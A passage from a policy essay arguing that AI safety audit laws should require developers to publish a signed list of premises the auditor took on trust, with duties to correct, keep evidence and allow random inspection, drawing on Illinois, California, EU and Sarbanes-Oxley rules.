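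That last point suits AI audits well. An auditor that has seen only one log would be claiming knowledge it doesn't have if it wrote that the developer reported all its runs. It could accurately write that it accepted the developer's statement about the other runs. Lawmakers could therefore make auditors liable for careless work and for leaving out a premise they knew they had accepted on trust, but protect them if the developer lied about a premise they had properly listed. Auditors would then have a financial reason to write an accurate statement of reliance. If they were liable for every developer's lie, they would more likely write very long lists of premises or refuse to do audits.

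### A legal duty to list what nobody verified

None of these laws requires a statement of reliance, but existing rules already contain most of the necessary parts. The table gives possible wording for four provisions and the nearest existing rule for each.

| Provision | Possible wording | Nearest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Signed list | With each claim that a model is safe enough to release, the developer shall publish every important premise for which the auditor has no independent evidence. A responsible officer shall sign the list after reasonable inquiry and shall not omit a material fact. | Illinois auditors sign their reports and describe the information they reviewed |
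| Duty to correct | A developer that learns that a listed premise is false or incomplete shall tell the auditor and the regulator within 72 hours and publish a correction within 15 days. | The 72-hour and 15-day deadlines for serious incidents |
| Retained evidence | The developer shall keep the records that bear on each listed premise, including test logs and training records, while the model is in use and for five years afterwards. | Illinois developers must keep the unredacted audit report for this period |
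| Power to inspect | The regulator, or an expert it appoints, may examine the evidence for any listed premise and need not say in advance which one it will choose. | The Commission's power to evaluate models under Article 92 |

The auditor should draft the list of premises, because a developer might leave out those it least wants examined. The officer's signature then confirms the facts behind the list. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a strong American precedent from financial reporting. It requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' reports, and one who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the law's requirements faces up to 20 years in prison. Personal penalties can deter a manager whose bonus depends on a release and who wouldn't have to pay a fine imposed on the company. Prison terms for mistaken claims about AI training would be excessive,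 but a personal fine for a knowingly false signature would be reasonable.

A duty to correct needs a lower penalty for developers that come forward. Suppose a developer discovers that an old assurance was false and sees a 5 per cent chance that anyone else will notice. If the full fine is €1.5 billion, the expected fine for staying silent is €75 million, and the developer saves money by correcting the record only if that costs less. A law that imposed the full fine either way would therefore encourage silence. The reduction should apply only if the developer reports the error before an investigator asks about it, and it shouldn't cover a lie the developer planned to correct after the release.

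The Illinois law falls furthest short on retaining evidence. It requires developers to keep the audit report and the information they redacted from published documents, but doesn't expressly require them to keep the underlying test logs. It also lets developers stop auditors from copying or removing materials, or from taking notes. An auditor who later suspects that a log has changed might have nothing to compare it with. Letting auditors keep a cryptographic commitment to each file they read would solve this.

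The other provisions depend heavily on the power to inspect. Suppose the statement for the invented model lists six premises, and the regulator examines one at random each year. If the developer has lied about one premise, the regulator has a one-in-six chance of choosing it. If an examination exposes half of all lies, the chance of discovery is about 8 per cent a year, and the expected penalty at the EU maximum is €125 million. That is less than the €200 million the developer gains by avoiding a delay, but two years of inspections would raise the expected penalty to about €240 million. Some premises, such as the claim that no other runs took place, would be hard to check even with full powers of inspection.

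An employee should also be able to tell the auditor that a listed premise is false without risking dismissal. A legislature could achieve this by adding the auditor to the list of people who can receive protected disclosures from employees.

### Cost, secrecy and capacity

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites a state estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the auditor registry. Illinois will charge its administrative costs to large developers. An audit at the lowest of the four assurance levels costs an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, which is at most 0.12 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. Listing the premises adds little to the cost of an audit, since the auditor has to know what it verified to write the report. Retaining large training records for years could cost considerably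 more.

The comparison also shows a weakness in the Illinois penalties. An audit at the second assurance level costs $1 million or more, while the maximum fine for a first failure to have an audit is $1 million. A developer that considered only these two sums could skip such an audit the first time. Bad publicity would probably deter a well-known company, but even the later fines of up to $3 million are small compared with the value of releasing without delay.

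A legally required list raises the same secrecy concerns as a voluntary one. Illinois already lets developers redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. The same rule could apply to a statement of reliance, as long as the regulator gets the complete version and can use it to choose what to inspect.

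Some companies may also say less if every answer carries a legal risk, and their lawyers could start to replace frank answers to evaluators with cautious ones. Lowering penalties for companies that quickly correct their answers would reduce this problem, and so would limiting the signed list to premises that could change the conclusion. The informal conversations in which evaluators learn what to ask would be harder to preserve.

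The most serious objection to requiring audits is a lack of capacity to carry them out. NetChoice (2026), an industry group, told Illinois lawmakers in May that frontier safety audits have no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods, yet companies would face penalties of up to $3 million. NetChoice represents companies that would rather avoid the duty, but the dates support part of its complaint. Illinois audits begin on 1 January 2028. California's criteria for verification organisations are due by the same day, and California's registry is due a year later.

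A shortage of auditors is a better argument against requiring them to verify everything than against requiring them to list what they didn't verify. A small team that can check only two of the six premises can still report accurately that it took the other four on trust. Inspections do need skilled people, so a regulator could begin by inspecting one premise per developer each year. It would learn more from one thorough inspection of training records than from superficial inspections of all six premises.
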